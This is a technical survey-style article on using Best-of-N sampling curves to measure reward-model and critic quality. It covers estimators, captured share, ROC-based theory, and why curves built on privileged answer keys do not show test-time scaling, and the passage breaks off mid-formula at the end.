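# Best-of-N Sampling as a Measure of Critic Quality, and How It Differs from Test-Time Scaling

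## What Best-of-N selection is and what its curve can measure

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get a better output from a generative model without retraining it. The model produces several candidates for the same input, something scores them, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the output. Engineers use it with language models that answer questions or write code, and with robot controllers that propose movements. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Researchers also use the procedure to measure how good the scorer is.

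The policy is the model that generates the candidates, and the judge is whatever scores them. One kind of judge is a reward model, which is trained, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give a response a numerical score. Another is a critic, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation, usually by predicting the reward that will eventually follow from it. A judge can also be a program that runs tests or a language model instructed to grade. Experiments also need a gold score, which is the measure of quality that the experimenter treats as true, such as whether a program passes the official tests or whether a final answer is correct.

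The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The policy receives an input and generates N candidates.
2. The judge gives each candidate a score.
3. The candidate with the highest score becomes the output, with some rule for ties.
4. In an experiment, the researcher looks up the gold score of that candidate.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes steps 1 to 3 as a random search for a high-reward output, with the reward model acting as a reranker. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding ten to each doesn't change which output is picked.

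### The curve and the two lines beside it

The average gold score of the selected response over many inputs, computed for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, gives the Best-of-N curve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the curve as the expected gold score of the response that the reward model ranks first in a random sample of K responses, for K from 1 to 32.

The curve can reuse the same candidates at every N. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of decisions that depend on written rules, stores sixteen responses per prompt and averages exactly over all subsets of size N. A response that the judge ranks r-th of the sixteen wins a random subset with probability C(16 − r, N − 1) / C(16, N), because the other N − 1 responses must all rank below it. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top-ranked response, for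 example, wins a quarter of all four-response subsets. Sixteen scores per prompt therefore give the whole curve, with no noise from drawing subsets.

An accuracy of 70% at N = 16 could be excellent or poor, depending on the candidates, so a curve needs two reference lines to be interpretable. The first is the expected gold score of a random pick, which is the average of the pool. This line is flat in N because picking at random from forty candidates is no better on average than picking from four. The second is the oracle curve, which is the result of always picking the candidate with the highest gold score.

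For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the oracle curve equals coverage (pass@N), the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. If c of sixteen stored responses are correct, Zhao and colleagues give coverage as 1 − C(16 − c, N) / C(16, N). With four correct responses, the oracle succeeds 25% of the time at N = 1, 73% at N = 4 and 96% at N = 8, while the random line stays at 25%. The oracle curve never falls as N grows, but a real judge's curve can, because a new candidate may be wrong and still outscore a correct one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that coverage doesn't depend on the judge and that no judge's success rate can exceed it.

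Suppose one prompt has four candidates with gold scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the judge picks the 0.6. A random pick averages 0.55 and the oracle gets 0.9, so the largest possible gain over a random pick is 0.35. The judge gained 0.05, so its captured share is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. The share is low even though the judge found the second-best candidate, because that candidate scores only slightly above the average. Picking the 0.5 would have given a share of about −14%, and picking the 0.2 would have given −100%.

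In general, the captured share is the judge's gain over a random pick divided by the oracle's gain over a random pick. Regret is the oracle's score minus the judge's, here 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. For right-or-wrong tasks it equals what Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. (The word has wider uses. Liu and colleagues also apply it to the shortfall of a whole trained policy.)

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls the captured share "recovery" and computes it from averages over all prompts. Averaging a separate ratio for each prompt would fail when a prompt's candidates are all equally good, because that ratio is zero over zero and therefore undefined. The study took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare model answers, with four candidates each, and had GPT-5 score every candidate from 0 to 100.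 The scores correlated with the gold scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the captured share was 21.0%.

The two numbers differ because most of the variance was between prompts, 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the gold scores. The judge gave lower scores on prompts where answers were generally weak, which raises the correlation but doesn't help choose among answers to one prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about twenty distinct score values, so it tied roughly two thirds of all pairs. Landesberg then rescaled the scores of five judges without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the captured share hardly changed, as expected, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

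### Why the candidates must stay the same

How much selection can gain depends on how far the best candidate exceeds the average one. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, a study of robot policies that predict the visual consequences of their actions, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this difference the selectable headroom and note that it exists before anyone chooses a scorer. The headroom depends on the policy, and thefraction captured depends on the judge. If judge A picks from one policy's candidates and judge B from another's, the difference between their results reflects both the policies and the judges. A frozen pool, in which the candidates are generated once, stored and scored by every judge, avoids this problem.

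Landesberg did this with five language models as judges on 500 shared prompts. GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the available gain, Claude Sonnet 4 47.7%, GPT-4.1-mini 43.6%, Gemini-2.5-flash 23.8% and Llama-3.3-70B 18.6%. The candidates were identical apart from a few prompts with missing scores, so the differences come from the judges.

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) applies the same design to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with five stored programs per problem. The last column below is calculated from Hu's percentages. The baseline is the first program generated, which can stand in for the random line because it is a random draw from the policy.

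| What did the picking | Problems solved | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first program) | 72.33% | 0% |
| Language model from another family | 74.31% | 17% |
| Tests that a model generated | 75.03% | 23% |
| Language model from the policy's family | 75.83% | 30% |
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.47% | 69% |
| Oracle | 84.07% | 100% |

The same policy left far less to gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In 87.54% of the pools, all five candidates gave the same letter, and the oracle beat the first answer by only 3.03 points. When Hu substituted a weaker policy, that margin shrank to 0.67 points. No judge could have gained more than the oracle did, so anyone comparing raw gains across the two benchmarks would mistake the similarity of the candidates for poor judging. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about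 videos, similarly reports that adding a verifier did not help, and sometimes did significant harm, in pools where majority voting already reached the ceiling.

Dividing by the headroom makes results from different pools easier to compare, but a judge's captured share still depends on the pool. Landesberg had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt. Adding it to the pool raised the same judge's captured share from 21.0% to 67.2%, because avoiding an obviously bad answer is easy and counts as captured gain.

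A frozen pool also needs a barrier to keep the gold score from leaking to the judge. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) removed the correctness labels and benchmark answers from their stored candidates before any judge ran, and restored them only after the judge had made its pick.

Noise in the gold score can also make the oracle look better than it is. If four identical candidate actions each succeed half the time and the experimenter tries each one once, at least one succeeds in 15 cases out of 16. The oracle then appears to reach 94% against a random pick's 50%, although the true headroom is zero. Gao and colleagues found this effect in robot simulations, where an oracle that ran each candidate once appeared to gain 12.3 points. When they chose a candidate using some runs and scored it on a different run, only 9% of that gain remained.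 Comparing a judge with the uncorrected oracle would make the judge look much worse than it is, because most of the oracle's apparent gain was luck.

### Two uses of one plot

People more often read the curve as a forecast than as a measure of a judge. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) treats it as a test-time scaling curve, which readers can use to decide how many answers are worth generating. Test-time scaling means improving a deployed system's results by spending more computation on each query, without changing the policy's weights. Across the 185 sets of scored answers in the study, the median curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth answer, so it might be reasonable to stop there.

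A forecast needs a judge that will be available when the system runs. When researchers only want to measure how well a judge ranks candidates, the judge can use any information. The important case is privileged information, such as an answer key, which the judge has during the experiment but will not have in deployment. A judge that compares each candidate with the key will pick a correct one whenever the pool contains one, but users ask questions for which nobody has a key.

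Such judges are common in training. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the critic the reference answer to a mathematics problem while the policy receives only the problem, on the grounds that the critic is needed only during training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares such a critic with one that sees only the policy's inputs. A Best-of-N curve could rank both critics fairly, though only the second could also select answers for users.

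The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Sarkar and Baichoo allow the score to come from a reward model, a count of passed unit tests or the policy's own confidence, and their results hold regardless of the source. The plot doesn't show the judge's inputs, which determine whether the curve forecasts anything.

The two uses can also call for different prompts. Frick and colleagues discard prompts on which the policy's responses were all right or all wrong, and most of those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. This is sensible for comparing reward models, since every reward model gets the same result on a uniform pool. But the resulting curve covers only the selected prompts, and a deployed system would receive the discarded ones too. Zhao and colleagues report results both for all pools and for only those where the choice could matter.

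### Three things that papers call scaling

"Scaling" in this literature can mean drawing more candidates, using a larger or better-trained judge, or spending more computation on each judgement. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise treat the number of generations, the number of verifiers, model size and the inference budget as separate axes. Drawing more candidates moves the result to the right along one curve, while either of the other two changes produces a new curve over the same candidates.

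Vaidya and colleagues varied the first two separately. Their judge, CALVER, is a program that checks answers about cause and effect against formal rules. It reached 42.1% on their main benchmark, while voting, a reward model and a language-model judge scored near 30% on the same candidate pools. CALVER's lead grew as the number of candidates rose to 32, and enlarging the language-model judge to 72 billion parameters did not eliminate that lead. The comparison somewhat favors CALVER, because its central check applies the same criterion as that benchmark's grading.

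*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tests how training changes a critic by having nine of its checkpoints, saved 100 training steps apart, each score the attempts of ten versions of the policy. The critic's ranking improved with training, but its calibration did not always. Between steps 200 and 300, the ranking got better while precision at the chosen cut-off fell from 0.80 to 0.54, because more than half of the scores had drifted outside the range from 0 to 1. That drift is a serious fault in a filter that accepts everything above a cut-off. Best-of-N selection has no cut-off, so the drift does not affect it as long as the order of the scores stays the same.

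More computation per judgement can mean repeating the same judgement or using a different method of judging. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) scores each candidate solution to a research-level mathematics problem with 64 independent calls to the judge and averages the results. Landesberg replaced four separate scores per prompt with up to six head-to-head comparisons, and the captured share rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with N still at four. However, the records of those comparisons were incomplete, and head-to-head judging did worse than separate scores in a stricter test that counted the tokens each method used.

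The horizontal axis shows the number of candidates, N, but not the compute used to judge them. With 64 judge calls per candidate, a point at N = 16 requires 1,024 calls per query.

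## What theory predicts for a judge of a given quality

With a simple enough model of the policy and the judge, a formula gives the level at which a Best-of-N curve flattens and the conditions under which it falls. Comparing a real judge with this formula first requires a good estimate of the judge's Best-of-N curve.

### Estimating every point from one pool

Drawing fresh responses for every N from 1 to 16 would take at least 136 per prompt. The subset averaging that Zhao and colleagues applied to their stored pools of sixteen avoids this cost, and it works for a pool of any size. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, credit the method to a 2021 paper by Nakano and colleagues on WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web. Sort a pool of M scored responses from the judge's lowest score to its highest, and write g(i) for the gold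 score of the i-th response. The estimate for any N up to M is then

V(N) = sum over i from N to M of g(i) × C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

The fraction is the share of all size-N subsets that the i-th response wins.

Suppose a judge ranks four responses from worst to best, and their gold scores in that order are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. At N = 2 their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate is 0.617. The estimates for N = 1 to 4 are 0.55, 0.617, 0.575 and 0.6. A single prompt's curve is often this jagged, but the average over many prompts is much smoother.

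The estimator is unbiased because every subset of size N is a fair sample of N draws from the policy, but it becomes noisy as N approaches the pool size M. The top-ranked response has a weight of N/M, so at N = M the estimate is the gold score of that response alone. Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which leaves plenty of subsets at most values of N. With a pool of 16, there is only one subset per prompt at N = 16.

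The pool may also contain repeated responses or tied scores. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover both cases in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. If E members of the pool score at or below a given response and L score strictly below it, all copies of that response together get the weight [C(E, N) − C(L, N)] / C(M, N). If ties are broken at random, the same weight applies to the average gold score of different responses with tied scores. They also warn against choosing the N with the highest estimate, because noise can make a harmful N look best. Their safer rule compares lower confidence bounds on the improvement over N = 1, and stays at N = 1 if none is positive.

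### A judge that only accepts or rejects

The simplest judge gives each candidate a yes or a no, as a test suite does. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the probability that the judge accepts a correct one (the true-positive rate) and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). The system returns a random accepted candidate, and fails if there is none. For independent candidates, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the probability of success is

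[1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^N] × tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The success rate is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate, multiplied by the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. As N grows, the chance of accepting at least one candidate approaches 1, so the success rate approaches the precision.

Take p = 0.3 and t = 0.9, and compare a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers with one that accepts 2%.

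| N | Coverage | Success with f = 0.1 | Success with f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 76.6% | 88.5% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79.3% | 94.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 79.4% | 95.1% |

The two judges are almost impossible to tell apart at N = 2 and fifteen points apart at N = 16. Iyengar proves the general version: at small N an imperfect judge does nearly as well as one with no false positives, and the false positives matter only later. An experiment meant to compare judges therefore needs a fairly large N. (Both judges start below the policy's own 30% because they reject a tenth of correct answers, and the formula counts an empty-handed system as a failure. Returning a random rejected candidate instead would lift N = 1 to 30% and leave the ceiling unchanged.)

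At the ceiling, the odds that the final pick is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, so the ceiling depends on the judge only through the ratio of its two acceptance rates. Raising t from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the first judge's ceiling by less than two points, to 81%, while reducing f from 0.1 to 0.02 lifts it by almost sixteen points.

The ceiling also depends on the difficulty of the problem. The first judge has a ceiling of 79% when p is 0.3, but only 32% when p is 0.05, because there are more wrong answers for it to accept by mistake. It is therefore a mistake to put a benchmark's average p into the formula. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The real figure is 61%, since the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

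Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote would remove the false positives if its errors were independent, but an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose the first judge's 10% false-positive rate comes entirely from 15% of wrong answers, each of which fools it two times in three. With enough votes, the judge accepts all of those wrong answers and no others, so f rises to 0.15. If each correct answer passes nine times in ten, t rises to 1, and the ceiling falls from 79% to 74%. Voting lowers the ceiling when it multiplies f by more than it multiplies t. The judges in Iyengar's data met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

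### Graded scores and the ROC curve

Most judges give graded scores. Any cut-off turns such a judge into an accept-or-reject judge with its own t and f, and the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots t against f for every possible cut-off. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single prompt with right-or-wrong answers, p and the ROC curve fix the Best-of-N accuracy completely. If T(x) is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of x, then for N of at least 2

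accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) × ∫ ψ(x)^(N−1) dx, with x running from 0 to 1

where ψ(x) = (1 − p)(1 − x) + p(1 − T(x)) is the chance that a random candidate scores below the cut-off. The formula adds up the ways to fail. Best-of-N fails when a wrong candidate outscores the other N − 1. Any of the N candidates could be that wrong one, which gives the factor N(1 − p), and the integral averages over how high its score is.

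At N = 2, the gain over a single sample simplifies to p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the ROC curve. A is also the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. At very large N, the area hardly matters. The limit is the accept-or-reject ceiling with t/f replaced by the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner, where only the highest scores pass.

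Two judges can therefore perform equally at N = 2 and differently at large N. Consider three accept-or-reject judges with true- and false-positive rates of 100% and 20%, 90% and 10%, and 80% and 0%. All three have A = 0.9, so pairwise accuracy, the usual way to rate a reward model, would rank them as equals. Suppose p = 0.3 and the system returns a random candidate when the judge rejects everything. All three judges then reach 46.8% at N = 2, but they reach 68%, 77% and 90% at N = 8, and 68%, 79% and 100% in the limit of large N.

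Nobody can safely extend a Best-of-N accuracy curve beyond the values of N that were measured. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any judge whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and for any n, there are other judges whose curves match its curve as closely as one likes from N = 1 to n and then go to 0% or to 100%. They also saw a mild version of this on one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was almost identical for different judges up to N = 3 and then diverged.

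They also prove that the Best-of-N curve never falls if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it bends only downward. The slope at a given cut-off is the ratio of how common that score is among correct answers to how common it is among wrong ones. On a concave curve this ratio never drops as the score rises, so a higher score never makes a correct answer less likely. If accuracy falls with N, there must be a range of scores where it does. The theorem covers one prompt at a time, but an average of curves that never fall cannot fall either, so a real decline in a benchmark average means that some prompts have this problem.

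The relevant ROC curve is the one computed within a prompt, for the same reason that the within-prompt correlation mattered in Landesberg's study. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, Iyengar measured the area under a judge's ROC curve as 0.79 with scores pooled across tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

### Normally distributed scores

When quality is a matter of degree, a convenient model is that the judge's score and the gold score follow a joint normal distribution within each prompt, with correlation r. Standardize the judge's scores. The expected gold score of a candidate whose standardized score is z is then the prompt's average plus r × z × the standard deviation of the gold scores. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the largest z, so

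expected gain = r × (gold standard deviation) × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

| N | Oracle's gain, in gold standard deviations | Judge's gain when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

The oracle's gain is the same formula with r = 1, so the captured share equals r at every N. This makes the model a useful reference for judging real results. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and a captured share of 21.0%, a little below the 27% the model predicts. The judge's many ties may explain some of the shortfall.

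Extra candidates soon add little to the gain. Going from 4 to 64 candidates takes sixteen times as many samples but multiplies the gain by only 2.3. A judge with r = 0.5 needs about 32 candidates to match the oracle's gain with four. At N = 16, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the gain more than doubling the number of candidates does.

This curve never falls when r is positive, because the expected gold score rises linearly with the judge's score, without limit. A fall in real data therefore shows that the expected gold score declines somewhere among the high judge scores. That can happen when a judge occasionally makes enormous errors. If those errors are unrelated to quality, the top score in a large pool goes to the candidate with the largest error in its favor, and the curve falls back toward the random line. The curve falls below the random line only if the largest errors favor bad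 candidates, as when a reward model gives high scores to some kind of nonsense. Measuring r on ordinary candidates may not reveal such errors, since extreme scores are rare in a small sample.

### Competition between the tails

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes the extreme scores directly, using separate score distributions for correct and wrong answers. A pool of N candidates contains about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones, and the pick is correct if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the wrong ones. The outcome depends on typical scores when N is small and on the upper tails of the distributions when N is large.

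If both groups have normally distributed scores, the highest score in a group grows roughly as its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln N). The group with the larger standard deviation therefore has the higher top score once N is large enough, even if its mean is lower. This gives four phases.

| Phase | From N = 1 to N = 2 | At very large N | Scores of correct answers, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
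| iA | Improves | Approaches 100% | Higher mean, equal or wider spread |
| iB | Worsens | Approaches 100% | Lower mean, wider spread |
| iiA | Improves | Approaches 0% | Higher mean, narrower spread |
| iiB | Worsens | Approaches 0% | Lower mean, equal or narrower spread |

Phase iiA is the dangerous one, since a small trial would look encouraging. Yano and colleagues estimate that the tide turns near

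N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

N* is the point where the two expected maxima cross, which is only approximately the best N. It is extremely sensitive to the gap between the standard deviations. With means one unit apart, N* is about 23 if the standard deviations differ by 0.4, but about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2, which is too large for anyone to see the decline in practice.

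Both this model and the previous one use normal distributions, but only this one allows performance to fall as N grows, because wrong answers can have a wider spread of scores than correct ones. The previous model has a single joint distribution with one straight line through it. In ROC terms, the slope at the bottom-left corner is infinite when correct answers dominate the highest scores and zero when wrong answers do. Yano and colleagues call the cases in between critical, and expect them to be very rare because, with normal scores, they require identical distributions for correct and wrong answers. That argument assumes continuous scores. With a judge that only accepts or rejects, and sometimes accepts wrong answers, accuracy always levels off between 0% and 100%.

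The conditions for phase iiA seem to be common. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy. Correct answers had higher mean scores, and wrong answers often had larger variance in their scores.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) finds a finite best N in a quite different model, where the answer is a number. The policy is a Bayesian linear regression, so its candidates scatter around its best guess. The judge scores each candidate by its squared distance from a target value. If the target is close to the truth, more candidates always reduce the error. If it is far enough off, the error first falls and then rises. With strict Best-of-N, the pick converges on the judge's target as N grows, so the remaining error is the distance between that target and the truth. At moderate N, the pick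 has moved only part of the way from the policy's guess to the target and can be closer to the truth.

Halder and Pehlevan's formula for the best N, however, applies to a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores. Under that rule, the most useful judge usually has a target slightly beyond the truth, on the side away from the policy, because this offsets the policy's bias. Strict selection needs no such correction. With a judge whose target is the truth, its squared error shrinks as 1/N², so doubling the number of candidates cuts it to a quarter. Halder and Pehlevan also tested language models on GSM8K. They found a best N when a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model was the judge, but with a specialized mathematics judge the error kept falling almost continuously as N grew.

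### Whether Best-of-N makes the best use of a judge

If a judge's curve falls, the fault might lie with the judge or with the rule of always taking the top score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that the rule is partly to blame. They measure the judge by ε, its root-mean-square error on the policy's typical responses, and measure success by the expected gold score. Regret here means the shortfall against some better policy used for comparison, rather than against the best candidate in the pool. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound on the regret of Best-of-N is

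C/N + √N × ε

C measures how much more often the comparison policy gives its answers than the sampled policy does. Huang and colleagues call it coverage, but it is a different quantity from pass@N. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because Best-of-N can make any response up to N times more likely, including those the judge badly overrates.

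At the best N, the two terms balance at a regret of about ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N can't guarantee better than this, whereas the best possible method achieves about ε. For ε = 0.001, these regrets are about 0.01 and 0.001. Their own algorithm achieves the better rate by choosing a response at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so a response with an extreme score isn't certain to be chosen. Its guarantee also doesn't weaken as N grows. Both results concern the worst case. Huang and colleagues also show that Best-of-N matches the optimal rate if the comparison policy never favors any response too strongly.

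Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion (Block is an author of both papers). They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the pick beats a random response from the policy, with ties counting half. They measure the judge by how often it disagrees with the gold score about which of two responses is better. Under these definitions, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the method of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the pool, such as the best 5%. The guarantee for this simpler method does not weaken as N grows, whereas ordinary Best-of-N can still deteriorate when N is too large.

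The two conclusions are compatible, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a win. Suppose that one response in a thousand has a gold score of 100 and the others lie evenly between 0 and 1. A judge ranks the ordinary responses perfectly but always puts the rare ones last. At N = 100, the oracle's picks average about 10.4 and the judge's about 1.0, so the judge captures only 4% of the available gain. Both have a win rate of about 99%, and by that measure the judge captures 99.8% of the gain. The lower bounds for expected reward rely on rare responses like these, as Sriraman and Block point out.

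Their argument for the win rate is that human preferences usually come as comparisons, so there may be no true numerical reward to average. This is persuasive for chat responses, where it is hard to say what a score of 100 would mean. It is much less persuasive when the gold score is money earned or harm done, because then the size of the difference matters. For right-or-wrong tasks, the choice of measure doesn't matter, because the two agree up to a constant factor. On graded tasks, the choice can change which judge looks better.

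### What the curve cannot detect

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge whose scores are ten times the gold scores captures all of the available gain despite a large squared error. Sriraman and Block give this as a reason not to rate a Best-of-N judge by squared error, the measure Huang and colleagues use. For the same reason, the Best-of-N curve doesn't measure the distances between scores, which matter for other uses of a judge.

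The most important of these is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy generates responses, a reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The strength of the update depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a perfectly accurate reward model, one that orders every pair of responses correctly, is always optimal for Best-of-N, because its picks are as good as the oracle's.

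The same reward model can work very badly for training. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow if the scores vary little across the responses the policy is likely to give, no matter how accurately the model ranks them. The time needed to reach a given improvement has a lower bound that scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises the bound tenfold. They also show that, for a simplified policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model works because it scores a single good response much higher than all the others.

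They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong existing reward model as the gold score. Five trained reward models ordered between 59% and 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. A sixth was a version of the gold score that kept all responses in the same order but reduced the gaps between them. After normalization to a common scale, its variance was 0.111, while the trained models ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. On a Best-of-N curve, it would have ranked first and matched the gold score.

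Across these reward models, the gold-score improvement after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold score more than training on the unaltered gold score did, but with enough training the gold score under such models levels off sooner and may start to fall.

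## Why a curve made with privileged information is not test-time scaling

A Best-of-N curve predicts a deployed system's results only if that system has the information the judge used. Otherwise, that information can raise the curve in ways that extra computation may not match.

### What the extra information is worth

Let x be the prompt, which the deployed system has, and let z be the privileged information, which only the judge has. The judge gives each candidate y a score s(x, y, z). Suppose two situations have the same prompt and candidates but a different z, and the judge picks candidate 1 in one and candidate 2 in the other. A system without z can't reproduce these picks, because it receives the same input in both situations. However much computation it uses, it must either pick the same candidate in both or choose at random with the same probabilities.

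For a given pool, the best possible judge without z picks the candidate with the highest expected gold score. If gᵢ is the gold score of candidate i, this judge gets

max over i of E[gᵢ | x, pool]

The best possible judge with z can change its pick whenever z changes, so on average it gets

E over z of ( max over i of E[gᵢ | x, pool, z] )

On average, the judge with z does at least as well as the judge without it. This follows from Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average), because taking a maximum is a convex operation. The judge with z can always make the same pick as the judge without it, and has a reason to choose differently only when z favors another candidate. Their average results are equal only if one candidate is the best choice for every value of z. Since both judges choose from the same N candidates, the policy does the same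 amount of work for each, and the gap between their results is the value of z.

*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) derives the same inequality for forecasts of time series. Suppose the outcome will be 1 or −1 with equal chance and the two candidate forecasts are 1 and −1. Someone who picks a forecast after seeing the outcome has no error at all. Someone who has to commit beforehand has an expected squared error of 2 with either candidate, and of 1 with the best possible forecast, which is zero. Perfect selection in hindsight therefore doesn't show that any usable forecaster could improve. (Nor is it a ceiling for systems that may combine candidates. If the outcome is 0, picking either forecast gives an error of 1, while their average is exactly right.)

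The inequality compares ideal judges, but a real judge can get worse with more information. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, warn that too much extra context may degrade a critic even if it should help in theory. A poor curve from a privileged judge is therefore weak evidence that the information was useless.

### Guessing with an answer key

Suppose a policy guesses at random on questions with four options. If the judge has the answer key, Best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one of the N guesses is right, which happens with probability 1 − (3/4)^N. If the judge knows no more than the policy does, it can't tell which guess is right, so accuracy stays at 1/4 however large N is.

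| Judge's information | One guess | Best of 4 guesses | Best of 8 guesses | Free choice of option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the policy's | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Answer key | 25% | 68% | 90% | 100% |

Without the key, accuracy stays at 25% however many guesses the policy makes, even with majority voting or a thousand judge calls per guess. An engineer who mistook the lower row for a test-time scaling curve would expect eight samples to raise accuracy from 25% to 90%, but the deployed system would still get 25%.

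The last column shows how artificial the rise is. A judge with the answer key could answer every question correctly without sampling if it were allowed to write the answers itself. Sampling appears to help only because Best-of-N restricts the judge to choosing among the policy's sampled answers.

The layout of the table follows Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, who labels every oracle with the information I it may use and the set of actions A it may take. J*(I, A) is then the best result that any policy could achieve with that information and those actions. It can't fall when either I or A grows, since a policy can ignore information and leave actions unused. (A particular judge can still do worse as N grows, as the previous section showed.)

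Alzahrani tests an agent that invests in a simulated market with hidden periods of boom, stagnation and crisis, and measures its performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. An oracle that was always given the current period, but could only switch between two fixed portfolios, gained 0.07 over the best fixed mix, with a margin of error of 0.08. When the oracle had the same information but could choose separate portfolio weights for each period, the gain rose to 0.28.

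In Best-of-N, drawing more candidates enlarges A, and giving the critic a key enlarges I. The key adds nothing at N = 1, where there is only one candidate, and 43 points at N = 4. A test-time scaling curve shows what happens as A grows while I stays fixed at the information available to the deployed system. The privileged curve also shows what happens as A grows, but its I includes the key, which puts it in a different row of the table.

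Mathematics problems complicate this argument because the answer follows from the problem. *VASPO* (2026) notes that extra input adds no information in the strict sense if the prompt fully determines it. It only puts the prompt's information in a form that a critic of limited size can use. For a judge with unlimited computation, Jensen's inequality would become an equality here, and the answer key would not help.

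So for such problems it's more accurate to think of the key as work someone else has already done. The curve still doesn't show test-time scaling, because the deployed system would have to do that work itself and the horizontal axis doesn't include it. A judge that could solve every problem unaided would also have little need for the policy's candidates, since it could return its own solution.

### What a perfect key leaves to measure

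Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, splits the accuracy of a selection system on one problem into two factors:

accuracy = coverage × r

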